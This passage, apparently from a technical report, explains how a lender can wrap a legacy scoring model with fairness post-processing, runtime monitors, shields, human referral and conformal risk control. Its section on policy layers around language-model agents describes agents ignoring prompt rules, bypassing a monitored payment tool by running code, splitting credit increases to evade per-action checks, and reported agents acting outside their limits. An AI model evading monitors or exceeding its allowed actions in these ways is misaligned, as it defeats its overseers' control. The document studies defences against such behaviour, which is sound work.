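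If a wrapper has to make this model satisfy equalised odds, it can only treat all applicants alike, because the model's output contains only the applicant's group, which the decision may not depend on. The wrapper is then wrong half the time. A model trained under the constraint would have used payment history and been wrong 10 per cent of the time.

If the first model had returned accurate probabilities based on both facts, the wrapper could have recovered the payment history from score differences within each group. Woodworth and colleagues accept this, but argue that nobody learns perfect probabilities from limited data, and that a model restricted to a few variables can fail in the same way even when it returns probabilities. Their own procedure trains with an approximate constraint and then corrects the result with fresh data. They therefore reject correction as a substitute for fair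 training but keep it as a second step.

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) compared group cut-offs, which set a separate decision threshold for each group, with other fairness methods on real data. They trained about 11,000 models on six datasets, using ordinary methods and five that build in fairness before or during training. They argued that earlier comparisons had held group cut-offs to exact equality while allowing rival methods some slack, and had credited those methods with gains that came from a better underlying model. To remove the second advantage, they "unprocessed" each model by choosing the cut-offs that made it as accurate as possible with no fairness requirement. They then took the most accurate model and applied group cut-offs to it at every level of slack. It matched or beat all the others on every dataset, within the margin of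 error.

Moritz Hardt co-invented the method that he and Cruz defend, although they published their code and results for others to check. The finding's limits matter more here. The experiment covered only tables of data, not images or text, and measured accuracy against only one fairness criterion, equalised odds. On three of the five main datasets, a fairness method had produced the most accurate model, so the experiment does not show that fairness methods are useless in training. Most importantly, Cruz and Hardt could pick the best of a thousand models for each dataset, while an organisation with a legacy algorithm has to work with the scores that algorithm produces.

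A theorem in the 2016 paper explains both results. The corrected rule's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible fair rule by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the score and the best possible score. Modern methods come close to the best score on census tables, so little is lost there. In the counterexample, the distance was large because the model had discarded payment history. The lender therefore needs to know how good its old score is, which it can estimate by training a modern model on the same data and comparing the two.

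Xian and Zhao report a proof by Globus-Harris and colleagues that correcting a model's outputs works as well as training the model to be fair if its score is multicalibrated with respect to the models one might have trained instead. A similar condition makes a score an omnipredictor. Xian and Zhao's own analysis adds that errors in the score do more harm when an organisation demands more exact equality, so allowing a difference of a few percentage points may avoid a large loss of accuracy. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) proves that correction can be optimal, in a worst-case sense, for predicting quantities under demographic parity, and advises developers to focus on improving the model trained without the fairness constraint. *FedFACT* (2025), which studies models trained across several organisations' data, calls correction and fair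 training complementary. Correction takes little computation, but it cannot remove bias from what a model has learned to represent.

### Narla's tests across eight settings

Cruz and Hardt asked how well the method can work. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied a standard tool for the method, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, to ordinary models with default settings. The eight evaluations include criminal justice, bar examinations, consumer loans and farm loans, with up to three models in each and 21 combinations in all.

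The gap was the difference between the highest and lowest rates of positive predictions across groups. The demographic parity setting reduced this gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 0.2, but increased it in 3 of the 4 where it started below 0.05. In farm lending, for example, one gap between types of business rose from 0.009 to 0.031. The four cases with small starting gaps come from only two datasets, so they support little more than a warning to check the starting gap.

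One of the four, a gradient boosting model (an ensemble of small decision trees) on data from the American loan platform Lending Club, counts as an improvement. Before the adjustment, the model predicted default for less than 4 per cent of borrowers, but it did so 2.8 times as often in the lowest income quartile as in the highest. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97, close to parity. The tool achieved this by predicting default for about 40 per cent of borrowers in every quartile, although only 20 per cent of those in the data defaulted. A lender that looked only at the ratio would have seen a success, despite refusing about ten times as many people as before.

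Parity was probably not the main cause, because the decision objective changed at the same time. The original model flagged borrowers with a risk above 0.5. The tool was set to maximise balanced accuracy, which weights the error rates among defaulters and repayers equally. When a fifth of borrowers default, this moves the best single cut-off from 0.5 to 0.2, and many more people fall above it. Narla acknowledges the problem but did not test balanced accuracy without a parity constraint, which would separate the two effects. Neither cut-off was based on the costs of a loan, a mistake the lender could avoid by giving the tool its own values of r and L.

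The count of 9 in 14 has other caveats. Narla is a single independent researcher, and two of the eight evaluations use the same law school data. Counting that data once leaves 6 of 11 or 7 of 12. Very small groups also distort the gap. The criminal justice test set contained one Native American defendant, so that group's rate could only be 0 or 100 per cent. When Narla ignored groups of fewer than 30 people, 13 of the 14 cases improved, and the last one improved when the tool set its cut-offs on data that the model had not been trained on. For large gaps, the method therefore looks better than 9 in 14 suggests, provided that the user measures the gaps on groups of reasonable size.

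### What the score left out

If two applicants in the same group have the same score, a rule based only on the score, or on the score and group, must give them the same chance of a loan, however different they are. The rule can move the cut-off, relabel the scores or decide by lottery, but it cannot recover a difference that is missing from the model's score.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial algorithm that selected American patients for extra care. The programme was for people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because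 Black patients have less access to care. At the score that qualified patients for the programme automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated what would happen if sicker Black patients below the programme's cut-off score replaced healthier White patients above it, until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of selected patients would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They could calculate this because they had the patients' diagnoses. A wrapper with only the score and each patient's race could have admitted more Black patients by lowering their cut-off. But it would still have ranked them by expected cost, so a seriously ill woman who rarely sees a doctor would have stayed behind a healthier one who goes often.

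The researchers worked with the developer to repair the algorithm itself, replacing its cost target with one that combined cost and health. Under the old target, Black patients in the developer's national data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The new target reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

A wrapper that also receives the inputs can do part of this from outside. The lender's two groups share a score of 0.08 but have true default rates of 0.02 and 0.14. If a field on the application form separates them, an α-tree with one question could produce the correct risks by setting α to 1.59 for the safer group and 0.74 for the riskier one. The lender would then approve only the safer group and earn the full 80 euros per pair instead of 40. The larger correction falls outside the range in which Soen and colleagues guarantee that the new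 scores stay close to the old ones, which is unavoidable when the old scores are badly wrong.

Inputs can also stand in for a protected attribute that the lender may not use or does not know. *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) uses essentially the same formula as Fair Wrapping, with a small neural network in place of the tree. The network needs the protected attribute during training but not when it is used. A penalty keeps the correction close to 1, so that it changes few decisions that experts have already validated. In tests of demographic parity on two datasets, the method altered fewer decisions than other methods at similar levels of fairness and accuracy. Methods that were given each person's group at the time of the decision still achieved a better balance of fairness and accuracy.

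These adjustments all require records of the outcome that matters. The hospital patients' diagnoses were on file. The lender's model predicts early missed payments, so the lender needs records of loans old enough to have ended to correct the model for final defaults.

More data may not settle whether a correction is fair. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations with identical statistics for score, group and outcome. In one, the model uses something like the language spoken at home, which reveals an applicant's group but has no other bearing on repayment. In the other, it uses income, which differs between the groups and determines who repays. The same correction equalises the odds in both. Even with all the inputs, a lender cannot distinguish the two situations using the data alone, and has to rely on what it knows about why its borrowers default.

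## Blocking and replacing decisions while the system runs

Better scores and cut-offs improve the lender's decisions on average, but some limits have to hold every time. For example, if the lender's own bank funds at most 500,000 euros of loans, the total must never exceed that amount. A runtime monitor enforces such a cap by checking each decision before it takes effect.

### The monitor's loop

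Write E for the total the lender has outstanding, a for the amount of the proposed loan and C for the cap.

1. The scoring model proposes an approval, and the software around it holds the approval back.
2. The monitor looks up E, which is all this rule needs to know about past decisions.
3. It tests whether E + a ≤ C.
4. If so, the approval goes out and the monitor adds a to E. If not, the monitor blocks the approval or substitutes a fallback, such as a place on a waiting list or a referral to a loan officer.
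5. It records the proposal, the rule and the result.

When E is 499,000 euros, a loan of 1,000 euros passes, but the next one has to wait until somebody repays. As long as E starts below the cap C and only approved loans can raise it, E can never exceed C, however bad the scoring model is.

The guarantee fails if E is out of date. If two applications arrive in the same second and the monitor tests both against 499,000, it passes both and the total reaches 501,000. The monitor must reserve the money for one before testing the other. The agents in *EAIR*'s simulated companies broke their payment cap in a similar way, through payments that were each permitted. A monitor that kept one running total for all the agents could have blocked the payment that crossed the cap.

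### Conditions for a trustworthy monitor

Computer security has a standard for such checkers, the reference monitor, which became influential through a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force led by James P. Anderson. It sets four conditions:

- The system always invokes the monitor. The lender fails this condition if it checks an application on arrival but not again after a loan officer edits the amount.
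- Nobody can bypass it. An overnight program that renews loans directly in the database would do so.
- Nobody can tamper with it. The team whose bonus depends on loan volume should not be able to change C or E.
- It is small enough to verify. The exposure check takes a few lines of code, which a reviewer can read in full.

The lender also has to decide what happens when the monitor breaks down. If approvals wait until the monitor is running again, the cap still holds, but applicants get no answer in the meantime. If approvals go out unchecked, the lender can't enforce the cap until the fault is fixed.

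### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a system

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a system's steps and halt the system before a violation. Such a monitor knows what has happened so far but not what will happen next, or what would have happened otherwise. An enforceable rule must therefore meet three requirements:

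- It judges each run of the system on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Rules of this kind are safety properties. The exposure cap is one because it is broken at a definite moment, when a loan takes the total above 500,000 euros.

"Every complaint is eventually answered" is not a safety property. An answer could still arrive however long a customer has waited, so the monitor can never establish a violation. Schneider gives a similar example of a customer who has paid for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else until it has provided the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

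A deadline only partly solves the problem. "Every complaint is answered within 30 days" is a safety property, since the violation occurs at the end of day 30. But a monitor cannot enforce it by halting the system, because the complaints keep ageing. The lender could block all new loans while any unanswered complaint is more than 25 days old. A monitor can enforce that rule, which gives staff a strong reason to answer complaints but does not guarantee that they will.

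The first requirement excludes some fairness rules. Whether the postcode influenced a refusal depends on what the model would have decided with a different postcode, which a single run does not show. Schneider makes the same point about rules against leaking information. A monitor can, however, count how many northern and southern applicants the lender has approved and limit the difference.

A monitor never breaks a safety property by blocking more decisions than necessary. One that refused every applicant would enforce the exposure cap perfectly, so a proof of enforcement needs a separate count of the good decisions that the monitor blocks. Monitors run in sequence enforce all their rules, so the lender can write and check each rule separately, though the rules may still conflict.

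### Adding and withholding actions

*Edit Automata* (Walker, Bauer and Ligatti, 2003) studies monitors that can suppress a system's actions and insert their own. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extends the analysis to systems that may run forever and proves that such monitors can enforce more than safety properties.

The extra power comes from holding actions back. Suppose the lender wants an audit of every batch of loans. The monitor accepts the payment orders without carrying them out, waits for the audit, and then releases them all. Meanwhile, the system continues as if the payments had gone through. If the audit never happens, the monitor never releases the payments. The technique works for any rule under which an endless run is valid exactly when it keeps returning to a point where everything so far is in order. Ligatti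 and colleagues call these rules renewal properties.

The complaints rule fails even this weaker test. If each new complaint arrives before the lender has answered the previous one, the lender can answer every complaint and still always have one open. A monitor that held everything back until no complaint was open would then wait forever. Ligatti and colleagues show this for a program that opens and closes files or other resources, where the rule becomes enforceable only if there is a single resource.

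Their model also assumes that the monitor can suppress and insert whatever it needs to, an assumption they acknowledge is often false. For example, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. The lender's wrapper cannot suppress a customer's complaint or insert a proper answer without knowing the case. It can insert an automatic acknowledgement, which might satisfy a badly written rule about replies.

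### Events outside the wrapper's control

Supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Walter Wonham developed in the 1980s for industrial and other systems, divides events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can prevent, and uncontrollable ones, which it cannot. Basin et al. (2012) refine Schneider's analysis with a similar distinction between actions a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe.

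Loan approvals are controllable by the lender, but customers' use of existing credit lines is not. Suppose total borrowing is capped at 500,000 euros, and customers have borrowed 484,000 and can draw another 16,000 at any time. A monitor that checked only current borrowing would approve a new loan of 1,000 euros, after which customers could take the total to 501,000 and nobody could stop them. The monitor therefore has to block the loan, even though current borrowing is 16,000 euros below the cap. To enforce a limit, a monitor must keep the system out of any state from which uncontrollable events alone could break the limit.

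In this theory, a supervisor also cannot force the system to produce an event. If the lender's model refuses every self-employed applicant, a wrapper that blocks the refusals leaves those applicants with no decision. To approve any of them, the wrapper needs another way to make decisions.

### Switching to a trusted fallback

The Simplex architecture, a design from control engineering, provides a fallback for a complex controller that performs well but is hard to verify. The fallback is a simple controller that performs less well but is well understood. A switching rule leaves the complex controller in charge only while the simple one could still bring the system back to safety. Engineers then need to verify only the simple controller and the switching rule.

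The lender's complex controller is its scoring model, and its simple one might be a short scorecard whose loans have performed predictably for years. Deciding when to switch is difficult because loans take months to default. Suppose the lender can survive 100 defaults, or 90,000 euros of losses. It has had 40 defaults so far and has another 500 loans running. If 12 per cent of those default, it will have 60 more defaults even if it stops lending today. It therefore has to switch at 40 defaults, since waiting until 100 would be far too late.

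Shields apply a similar idea to single actions, particularly those of learning systems. A program uses the rule and a model of what can happen next to work out which actions leave some way of keeping the rule. The shield replaces any other action and otherwise leaves the choice to the learning system. The guarantee that the rule will be kept depends on how accurate the model is. A learning system may also adapt to having its actions replaced.

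### Fairness shields

Group cut-offs equalise approval rates only on average. In *Fairness Shields*, Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) designed a shield that keeps the gap between groups' approval rates within a limit for the decisions actually made. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) treats these shields as part of a general framework for systems that decide as events arrive.

The shield receives each applicant's group, the model's recommendation and the cost of changing it. It does not need the rest of the application or any access to the model. For a fixed number of decisions T and a permitted gap κ, it minimises the expected cost of its changes, subject to the gap being at most κ after decision T. A program works this out backwards from the last decision:

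v(h) = Σ θ(x) · min{ v(h, follow), v(h, change) + c }

Here h is the history so far, v(h) is the lowest expected cost from then on, θ(x) is the probability that the next case is x, and c is the cost of changing its recommendation. After the last decision, v is zero if the gap is within κ and infinite otherwise, so the shield avoids every path that could end in a violation. For approval rates, only four numbers in the history matter, the numbers of applicants and approvals in each group. This keeps the calculation small, and Cano and colleagues report that it took about a second for 100 decisions.

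Suppose the lender has a batch of ten applicants and allows the approval rates for northerners and southerners to differ by up to 10 percentage points. It has approved three of five northerners and two of four southerners. The last applicant is a southerner whom the model wants to refuse. A refusal would leave the rates at 60 and 40 per cent, so the shield approves the loan, which brings both rates to 60 per cent. She might have been refused if she had applied a day earlier, which would be hard to explain to her.

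Cano and colleagues tested the shields in simulations on four public datasets, with models trained by five methods, four of them designed for fairness. Without a shield, the decisions exceeded the permitted gap in 44 per cent of cases for demographic parity and 65 per cent for equal opportunity. With a shield, the gap was always within the limit at the end of the period. This guarantee holds even if the estimate of who will apply is wrong, although the shield's changes are then less efficient.

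The loss of accuracy varied widely. On German credit data, with gender as the protected attribute and a permitted gap of 10 points, the shields reduced accuracy by between 0.3 and 1.4 per cent for demographic parity, but by between 52 and 54 per cent for equal opportunity, which a lender could not accept. Most shielded runs also ended well below the permitted gap, especially for equal opportunity, which suggests that the shields intervened more than they needed to keep the final gap within the limit.

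Equal opportunity is also a problem in lending because the shield needs feedback after each decision on whether the applicant was a good risk, and a lender cannot get that in time.

Small groups can force a shield into extreme decisions. Suppose a batch has 20 applicants, the permitted gap between northern and southern approval rates is 10 percentage points, and the first 19 applicants are all northerners. If the last is a southerner, the southern approval rate will be either 0 or 100 per cent. To allow for that possibility, the shield must approve either at most one of the northerners or at least 18 of them.

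Keeping the gap small in every quarter does not keep it small over the year:

| Period | Approved, north | Approved, south | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 0 points |
| Second quarter | 18 of 20 (90%) | 72 of 80 (90%) | 0 points |
| Both together | 26 of 100 (26%) | 74 of 100 (74%) | 48 points |

Cano and colleagues tried three remedies over ten periods of 50 decisions. Reusing the same shield in each period kept the cumulative gap within the limit in 96 per cent of runs for demographic parity and in all runs for equal opportunity. Holding each group's approval rate within a fixed band succeeded less often, in 83 and 56 per cent of runs respectively, because the shield did not intervene when a period had too few people from one group. Recalculating the shield at the start of each period to account for past decisions succeeded in every run. This method's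 formal guarantee still requires enough applicants from both groups, which occurred in only about half the runs for equal opportunity.

### When two rules clash

Suppose the lender requires at least five approvals in every batch of ten applications and caps the batch's expected credit loss at 200 euros. After nine applications it has approved four people, each with p = 0.05 and an expected loss of 45 euros, for a total of 180 euros. The tenth applicant has p = 0.08.

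| Decision on the tenth applicant | Approvals (at least 5) | Expected loss (at most 200 euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 5 | 252 |
| Refuse | 4 | 180 |

When each of the two possible decisions breaks a different rule, two monitors that each enforce one rule correctly would together block both decisions. Ligatti and colleagues prove more generally that no monitor can enforce a rule that every possible run violates, because the monitor has no valid output to produce.

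The lender can sometimes avoid the clash by looking ahead. If it had earlier refused somebody with p = 0.02, approving that person would have brought the total to five loans with an expected loss of 198 euros. But if all ten applicants have p of at least 0.05, any five loans have an expected loss of at least 225 euros, and the lender cannot satisfy both rules. Since it doesn't know which applicants will come, it has to decide beforehand which rule to break if the two conflict. It might keep the loss cap and have the wrapper report each missed floor to the credit officer. Referring the tenth applicant to a loan officer only postpones the choice, unless the rules exempt referred cases.

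### Policy layers around language-model agents

A language-model agent can send messages, move money and write programs, and it may not follow the rules in its prompt. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, therefore propose placing checks on the path between agents, tools and data, so that the limits do not depend on any agent following those rules.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such checks. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. The lender might write a rule that is triggered when an agent tries to raise a customer's credit limit, checks whether the new limit is above 2,000 euros, and if so requests a loan officer's consent. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or have the language model reconsider.

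They first tested rules on an agent that writes and runs code, using 25 kinds of risky request with 30 examples of each. The agent tried to run a program for 422 of the 750 requests, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79 per cent. The rules flagged nothing for two kinds of request because the programs did not contain the requested flaw. Without those two kinds, the rate is 91 per cent, which is probably the basis for the paper's claim that the rules stop over 90 per cent of unsafe code. Most of the remaining misses were programs that could leak information indirectly, of which the rules flagged only 3 out of 25.

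Wang and colleagues inspected the 333 flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run. So about one flag in six was a false alarm, even though every request was meant to be risky.

The second test used an agent that controls a robotic arm. Without rules, the agent completed up to 79 per cent of the hazardous tasks in a category, and with rules it completed none. But its success rate on safe tasks also fell, from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. In a third test, on self-driving software, the rules prevented every violation in the eight scenarios.

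The researchers wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the risks they were testing. The results show that the language can express useful rules, but they provide little evidence about risks that nobody has described. In a harder test, OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules, using examples for the code and robot agents, and the researchers applied them to new cases. These rules caught 87 per cent of risky programs and 71 per cent of the robot's hazards, and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

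About 96 per cent of the robot actions that o1's rules stopped were hazardous. That figure would be much lower where hazards are rare. Suppose an agent at the lender takes 10,000 actions, 50 of them harmful. A rule that blocks 90 per cent of the harmful actions and 2 per cent of the rest would stop 45 harmful actions and 199 harmless ones.

Wang and colleagues report that their checks add only milliseconds, but the responses can take longer. Asking a person for consent takes as long as the person needs to answer, and having the language model reconsider requires another run of the model. The lender should measure the delay from these responses separately from the time needed to evaluate a rule.

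A rule about single actions also misses harm spread over several permitted steps. If an agent may raise a credit limit by up to 500 euros without consent, it can add 2,000 euros through five increases of 400. A monitor that adds up the increases for each customer would catch this, but not increases spread over several accounts belonging to the same person. Conditions in *AgentSpec* can refer to earlier actions, but somebody still has to think of the harmful combination and work out which records reveal it.

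An agent can also reach the same result by different routes. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has identified every way to send one, including those deep in the system. An agent that can run code may make a payment without using the payment tool that triggers the rule. In 2026 several developers reported agents acting outside their intended limits, so an organisation must show that its monitor covers every route. The lender can start by comparing its bank statements with the monitor's records, since any payment without a matching entry bypassed the monitor.

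## Sending doubtful cases to people

When a monitor blocks a decision, the case often goes to a person, such as a loan officer. A lender can also refer an application that breaks no rule if its score leaves the right decision in doubt. Each review takes an officer's time and delays the applicant's answer, so the lender has to decide which applications are worth reviewing.

### When a review is worth its cost

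Approving an applicant has an expected cost of 900p euros, the loss on a default times its probability. Refusing has an expected cost of 100(1 − p), the profit the lender gives up if the applicant would have repaid. The best automatic decision costs the smaller of the two:

m(p) = min{900p, 100(1 − p)}

If a review costs c and the reviewer removes a share s of m(p), the lender should refer an application when s · m(p) is greater than c.

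| Cost of a review (euros) | Share of the expected cost removed | Refer when p is between |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% (perfect reviewer) | 0.056 and 0.50 |
| 50 | 80% | 0.069 and 0.375 |
| 50 | 50% | never |
| 20 | 50% | 0.044 and 0.60 |

The third row follows from the maximum of m(p), which is 90 euros at the cut-off of 0.10. A reviewer who removes half of m(p) saves at most 45 euros, which is less than the 50 euros the review costs.

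Reviews are worth most for applicants near the cut-off, who are not the most uncertain ones. An applicant with p = 0.5 is as likely to repay as not, but refusing her costs only 50 euros on average, so even a perfect review gains nothing.

In the earlier group of 1,000 applicants, 400 have p = 0.02, 300 have 0.06, 200 have 0.09 and 100 have 0.15. If reviewers are perfect and each review costs 50 euros, the lender should refer everyone except the 400 applicants at 0.02, which raises its expected profit from 46,000 to 56,900 euros. The 300 applicants at 0.06 contribute only 4 euros each to this gain. If the officers have time for just 200 reviews, they should review the 100 applicants at 0.15 and half of those at 0.09, for a gain of 6,600 euros.

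The rule needs a calibrated score and a realistic value of s. No officer knows who will default, so she can only reduce the doubt that comes from missing information, for example by asking for a payslip. The lender can measure her contribution by letting the model decide a random share of the referred cases and comparing the two groups' average profit per applicant, net of review costs. Refused applicants count as zero profit, so the lender does not need to know whether they would have repaid.

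### Learning to defer

Using a single value of s assumes that officers are equally helpful with everyone. Learning to defer, which *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits to Madras and colleagues, trains the referral rule on the reviewers' record. In the version in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025), the penalty for keeping a case is the model's loss on it, and the penalty for passing it to expert j is that expert's loss plus a fixed fee αⱼ. The rule should send each case wherever the expected penalty is lowest.

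For example, two applicants both have p = 0.08, so the automatic cost is 72 euros for each. One is self-employed, and an officer who reads her accounts reduces the expected cost to 10 euros. Adding the 50-euro fee brings the total to 60, so referring her is cheaper. The other has just moved from abroad and has no records to read. An officer reduces his expected cost only to 60 euros, or 110 with the fee, so the model should decide alone. The learned rule therefore gives less human attention to people who are hard to assess on paper, which the lender may not want.

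*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) distinguishes two ways to train such a rule. The one-stage method trains the predictor and the referral rule together. The two-stage method keeps an existing predictor fixed and trains only the referral rule, which suits a legacy algorithm. Training also requires the experts' decisions on past cases. If the lender wants three officers to judge the same 1,000 applications at 50 euros per judgement, the training data costs 150,000 euros. The paper aims to reduce this expense.

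The deferral cost is hard to minimise directly, so programs minimise a smoother substitute. The usual guarantee, Bayes-consistency, is that a rule that minimises the substitute over all possible rules also minimises the real cost. A lender with a few thousand cases and a simple rule may still be some way from that minimum. The rule is also trained on decisions by the officers who worked there at the time, so it may be wrong about their successors.

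### Uncertainty wrappers

The score p reflects what the model knows about the applicant, but it may not reflect whether the data is any good. Michael Kläs and colleagues at the Fraunhofer research institute IESE in Germany developed the uncertainty wrapper, which estimates from outside how likely a model's result is to be wrong. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, distinguish three sources of error: the limits of the model itself, poor input, and use outside the conditions the model was built for. The wrapper treats the model as a black box and works as follows:

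1. It checks whether the case is within the model's intended scope. For a system that reads traffic signs, this could mean comparing the car's location with the region the system covers.
2. It measures factors that affect the quality of the input, such as rain on the camera.
3. A decision tree, built from past cases, sorts the new case into a group with similar input quality.
4. The wrapper looks up how often the model was wrong in that group, using representative cases that played no part in building the tree. It reports an upper limit on the error rate at a chosen level of confidence.
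5. It combines this limit with the probability that the case is out of scope.

In lending, the quality factors might be the age of the credit report and whether the applicant proved her income with a payslip or merely stated it. Suppose one group contains 50 past approvals and no defaults. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit on the default rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8 per cent. An approval could then cost up to 52 euros on average, slightly more than a perfect review, so a cautious lender would refer the case. With 500 approvals and no defaults, the limit falls to 0.6 per cent and the referral is unnecessary.

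People can read the tree, but its boundaries are abrupt. If it splits at a credit report age of 90 days, an applicant whose report is 91 days old may face a review that she would have avoided two days earlier. Gerber and colleagues tested five alternatives on simulated pedestrian detection. All five made the boundaries more gradual, and random forests, which average many trees, looked most promising for accuracy. But the alternatives were harder to interpret and took longer to run.

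*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to flow cytometry, a technique for analysing cells, so that users can judge whether to rely on a result. *Dirichlet uncertainty wrappers for actionable algorithm accuracy accountability and auditability* (2019) presents a different wrapper, for black-box models bought from other companies, which rejects cases where the uncertainty is too high.

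### Conformal risk control

Some organisations would rather set the error rate and let it determine the number of referrals. "Conformal Risk Control" (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to do this for any model. The method has one setting, λ, and raising it makes the wrapper more cautious. The lender's wrapper could approve applicants automatically only when p is at most 1 − λ, and refer everyone else.

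The calibration step uses n past cases with known outcomes. For each possible λ, the lender calculates the average loss R(λ) on these cases. Here, a case has a loss of 1 if the wrapper would have approved it automatically and the borrower defaulted, and 0 otherwise. If α is the highest acceptable average loss and B the largest possible loss on one case, the lender chooses the smallest λ for which

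n/(n + 1) · R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

The second term counts the next applicant as a default. With 999 past cases, α = 0.02 and B = 1, the condition allows at most 19 automatic approvals that ended in default. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss on the next case is then at most α. The proof does not require an accurate model, because a poor one leads to more referrals.

The guarantee requires the new case to resemble the calibration cases. Formally, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. When a large employer closes, loan applicants' risk rises and the guarantee no longer applies. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) warns that such methods may fail when the data changes. A lender's calibration cases are always old because loans take so long to end.

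The loss must also never rise as the wrapper becomes more cautious. The lender's loss meets this condition because it measures bad automatic approvals as a share of all applicants. But the lender may care more about the default rate among automatic approvals, which can rise. Suppose a cut-off gives 500 automatic approvals with 20 defaults, a rate of 4 per cent. A stricter cut-off could leave 400 approvals with 18 defaults, or 4.5 per cent.

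Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the guarantee to such rates by adding a margin for instability. If K is the largest number of places the cut-off moves in the ranking of cases when one case is left out, the error rate is at most

α + 2 · max{α, 1 − α} · E[K] / (n + 1)

With α = 0.04, 999 cases and an average K of 5, the margin is about one percentage point. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, study the setting where the organisation chooses from m preset cut-offs. With n cases, their margin is of the order of √(log(m)/n), so halving it takes about four times as many cases.

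The lender's calculation also counts every referred case as a success, even though an officer may approve someone who then defaults. Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this problem more directly in *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*. Their wrapper keeps an existing policy's decisions unless switching to a fallback would reduce the risk of a bad outcome by more than a threshold set from calibration data. They prove that the best possible wrapper has this form. In tests on chest X-rays, language-model routing and synthetic data, it met or nearly met the risk limits and kept many more of the original decisions than random switching did.

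Their exact guarantee requires a fallback that can never produce the bad outcome. With any other fallback, the risk may exceed the limit, though under further conditions the excess shrinks roughly in proportion to log(n)/n. Refusing every doubtful applicant would satisfy the exact guarantee's requirement, since a refused applicant cannot default. Referring applicants to a loan officer does not, so a lender that relies on referrals needs data on how the officers' decisions turned out.

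### What an average guarantee leaves out

Suppose 900 of every 1,000 applicants are southerners and 100 are northerners. The wrapper automatically approves nine southerners and eleven northerners who then default. These cases make up 2 per cent of all applicants, which meets the target, but the rate is 1 per cent in the south and 11 per cent in the north. The guarantee covers an applicant drawn at random from the whole pool, which is mostly southerners.

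The lender can calibrate each group separately if it has enough cases. With α = 0.02, the cut-off for a group with 99 past cases can allow at most one bad automatic approval among them. With fewer than 49 cases, the term B/(n + 1) alone exceeds 0.02, so no cut-off qualifies even if nobody has ever defaulted. The lender must then refer the whole group, and its members would always wait longer for an answer.

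The guarantee is also an average over the calibration samples the lender might have drawn. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on images of gut polyps, with a 10 per cent limit on the share of polyp tissue missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the system missed 9.87 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 45 per cent of the splits exceeded the limit, although some of that spread comes from the small test sets. An organisation draws one sample and deploys one wrapper, so Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, propose a guarantee for that single predictor.

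### Testing an escalation rule in simulation

A referral rule that works well on most days can fail in a recession, when more applicants are near the cut-off and officers have less time for each. *Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) proposes simulating a decision policy many times, including its rules for escalating cases to people, and judging it by the outcomes. The paper's system, MAP-AI, estimates the average result, the probability of breaking a limit, and the average loss in the worst few per cent of runs. An organisation sets a maximum for each of the last two, and can then choose the policy with the best average result among those that stay within both.

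Duffey's worked example has 20 steps, each with a 2 per cent chance that conditions turn permanently bad. An aggressive policy earns 1.2 points per step in good conditions and a cautious one earns 1.0. Both lose 2 points per step in bad conditions, and the aggressive policy loses another 10 when conditions turn. A run breaks the limit if it ends at −40 or below. Over 200,000 runs, the aggressive policy averaged 8.75 points and broke the limit in 7.8 per cent of runs, while the cautious one averaged 8.87 and broke it in 2.0 per cent. The averages were similar, but an organisation that ignored the worst cases would still have chosen the cautious policy.

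The same example can test an escalation rule. Suppose a person can step in before the 10-point loss and succeeds half the time. The aggressive policy then breaks the limit in about 4.9 per cent of runs. Even if the person always succeeded, the rate would not fall below 2 per cent, because a run that turns bad at the first step ends at −40 anyway. If the organisation accepts 3 per cent, the person must succeed about 83 per cent of the time.

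Duffey argues that organisations should measure the effect of human involvement rather than assume it. He reports that approval gates and overrides reduce the worst losses without eliminating them, but he gives no figures. In his later example of an AI agent, he assumes that escalating a case removes the risk of catastrophe, the kind of assumption he warns against. The simulation is only as good as its estimate of what reviewers do, which has to come from studies of real people.

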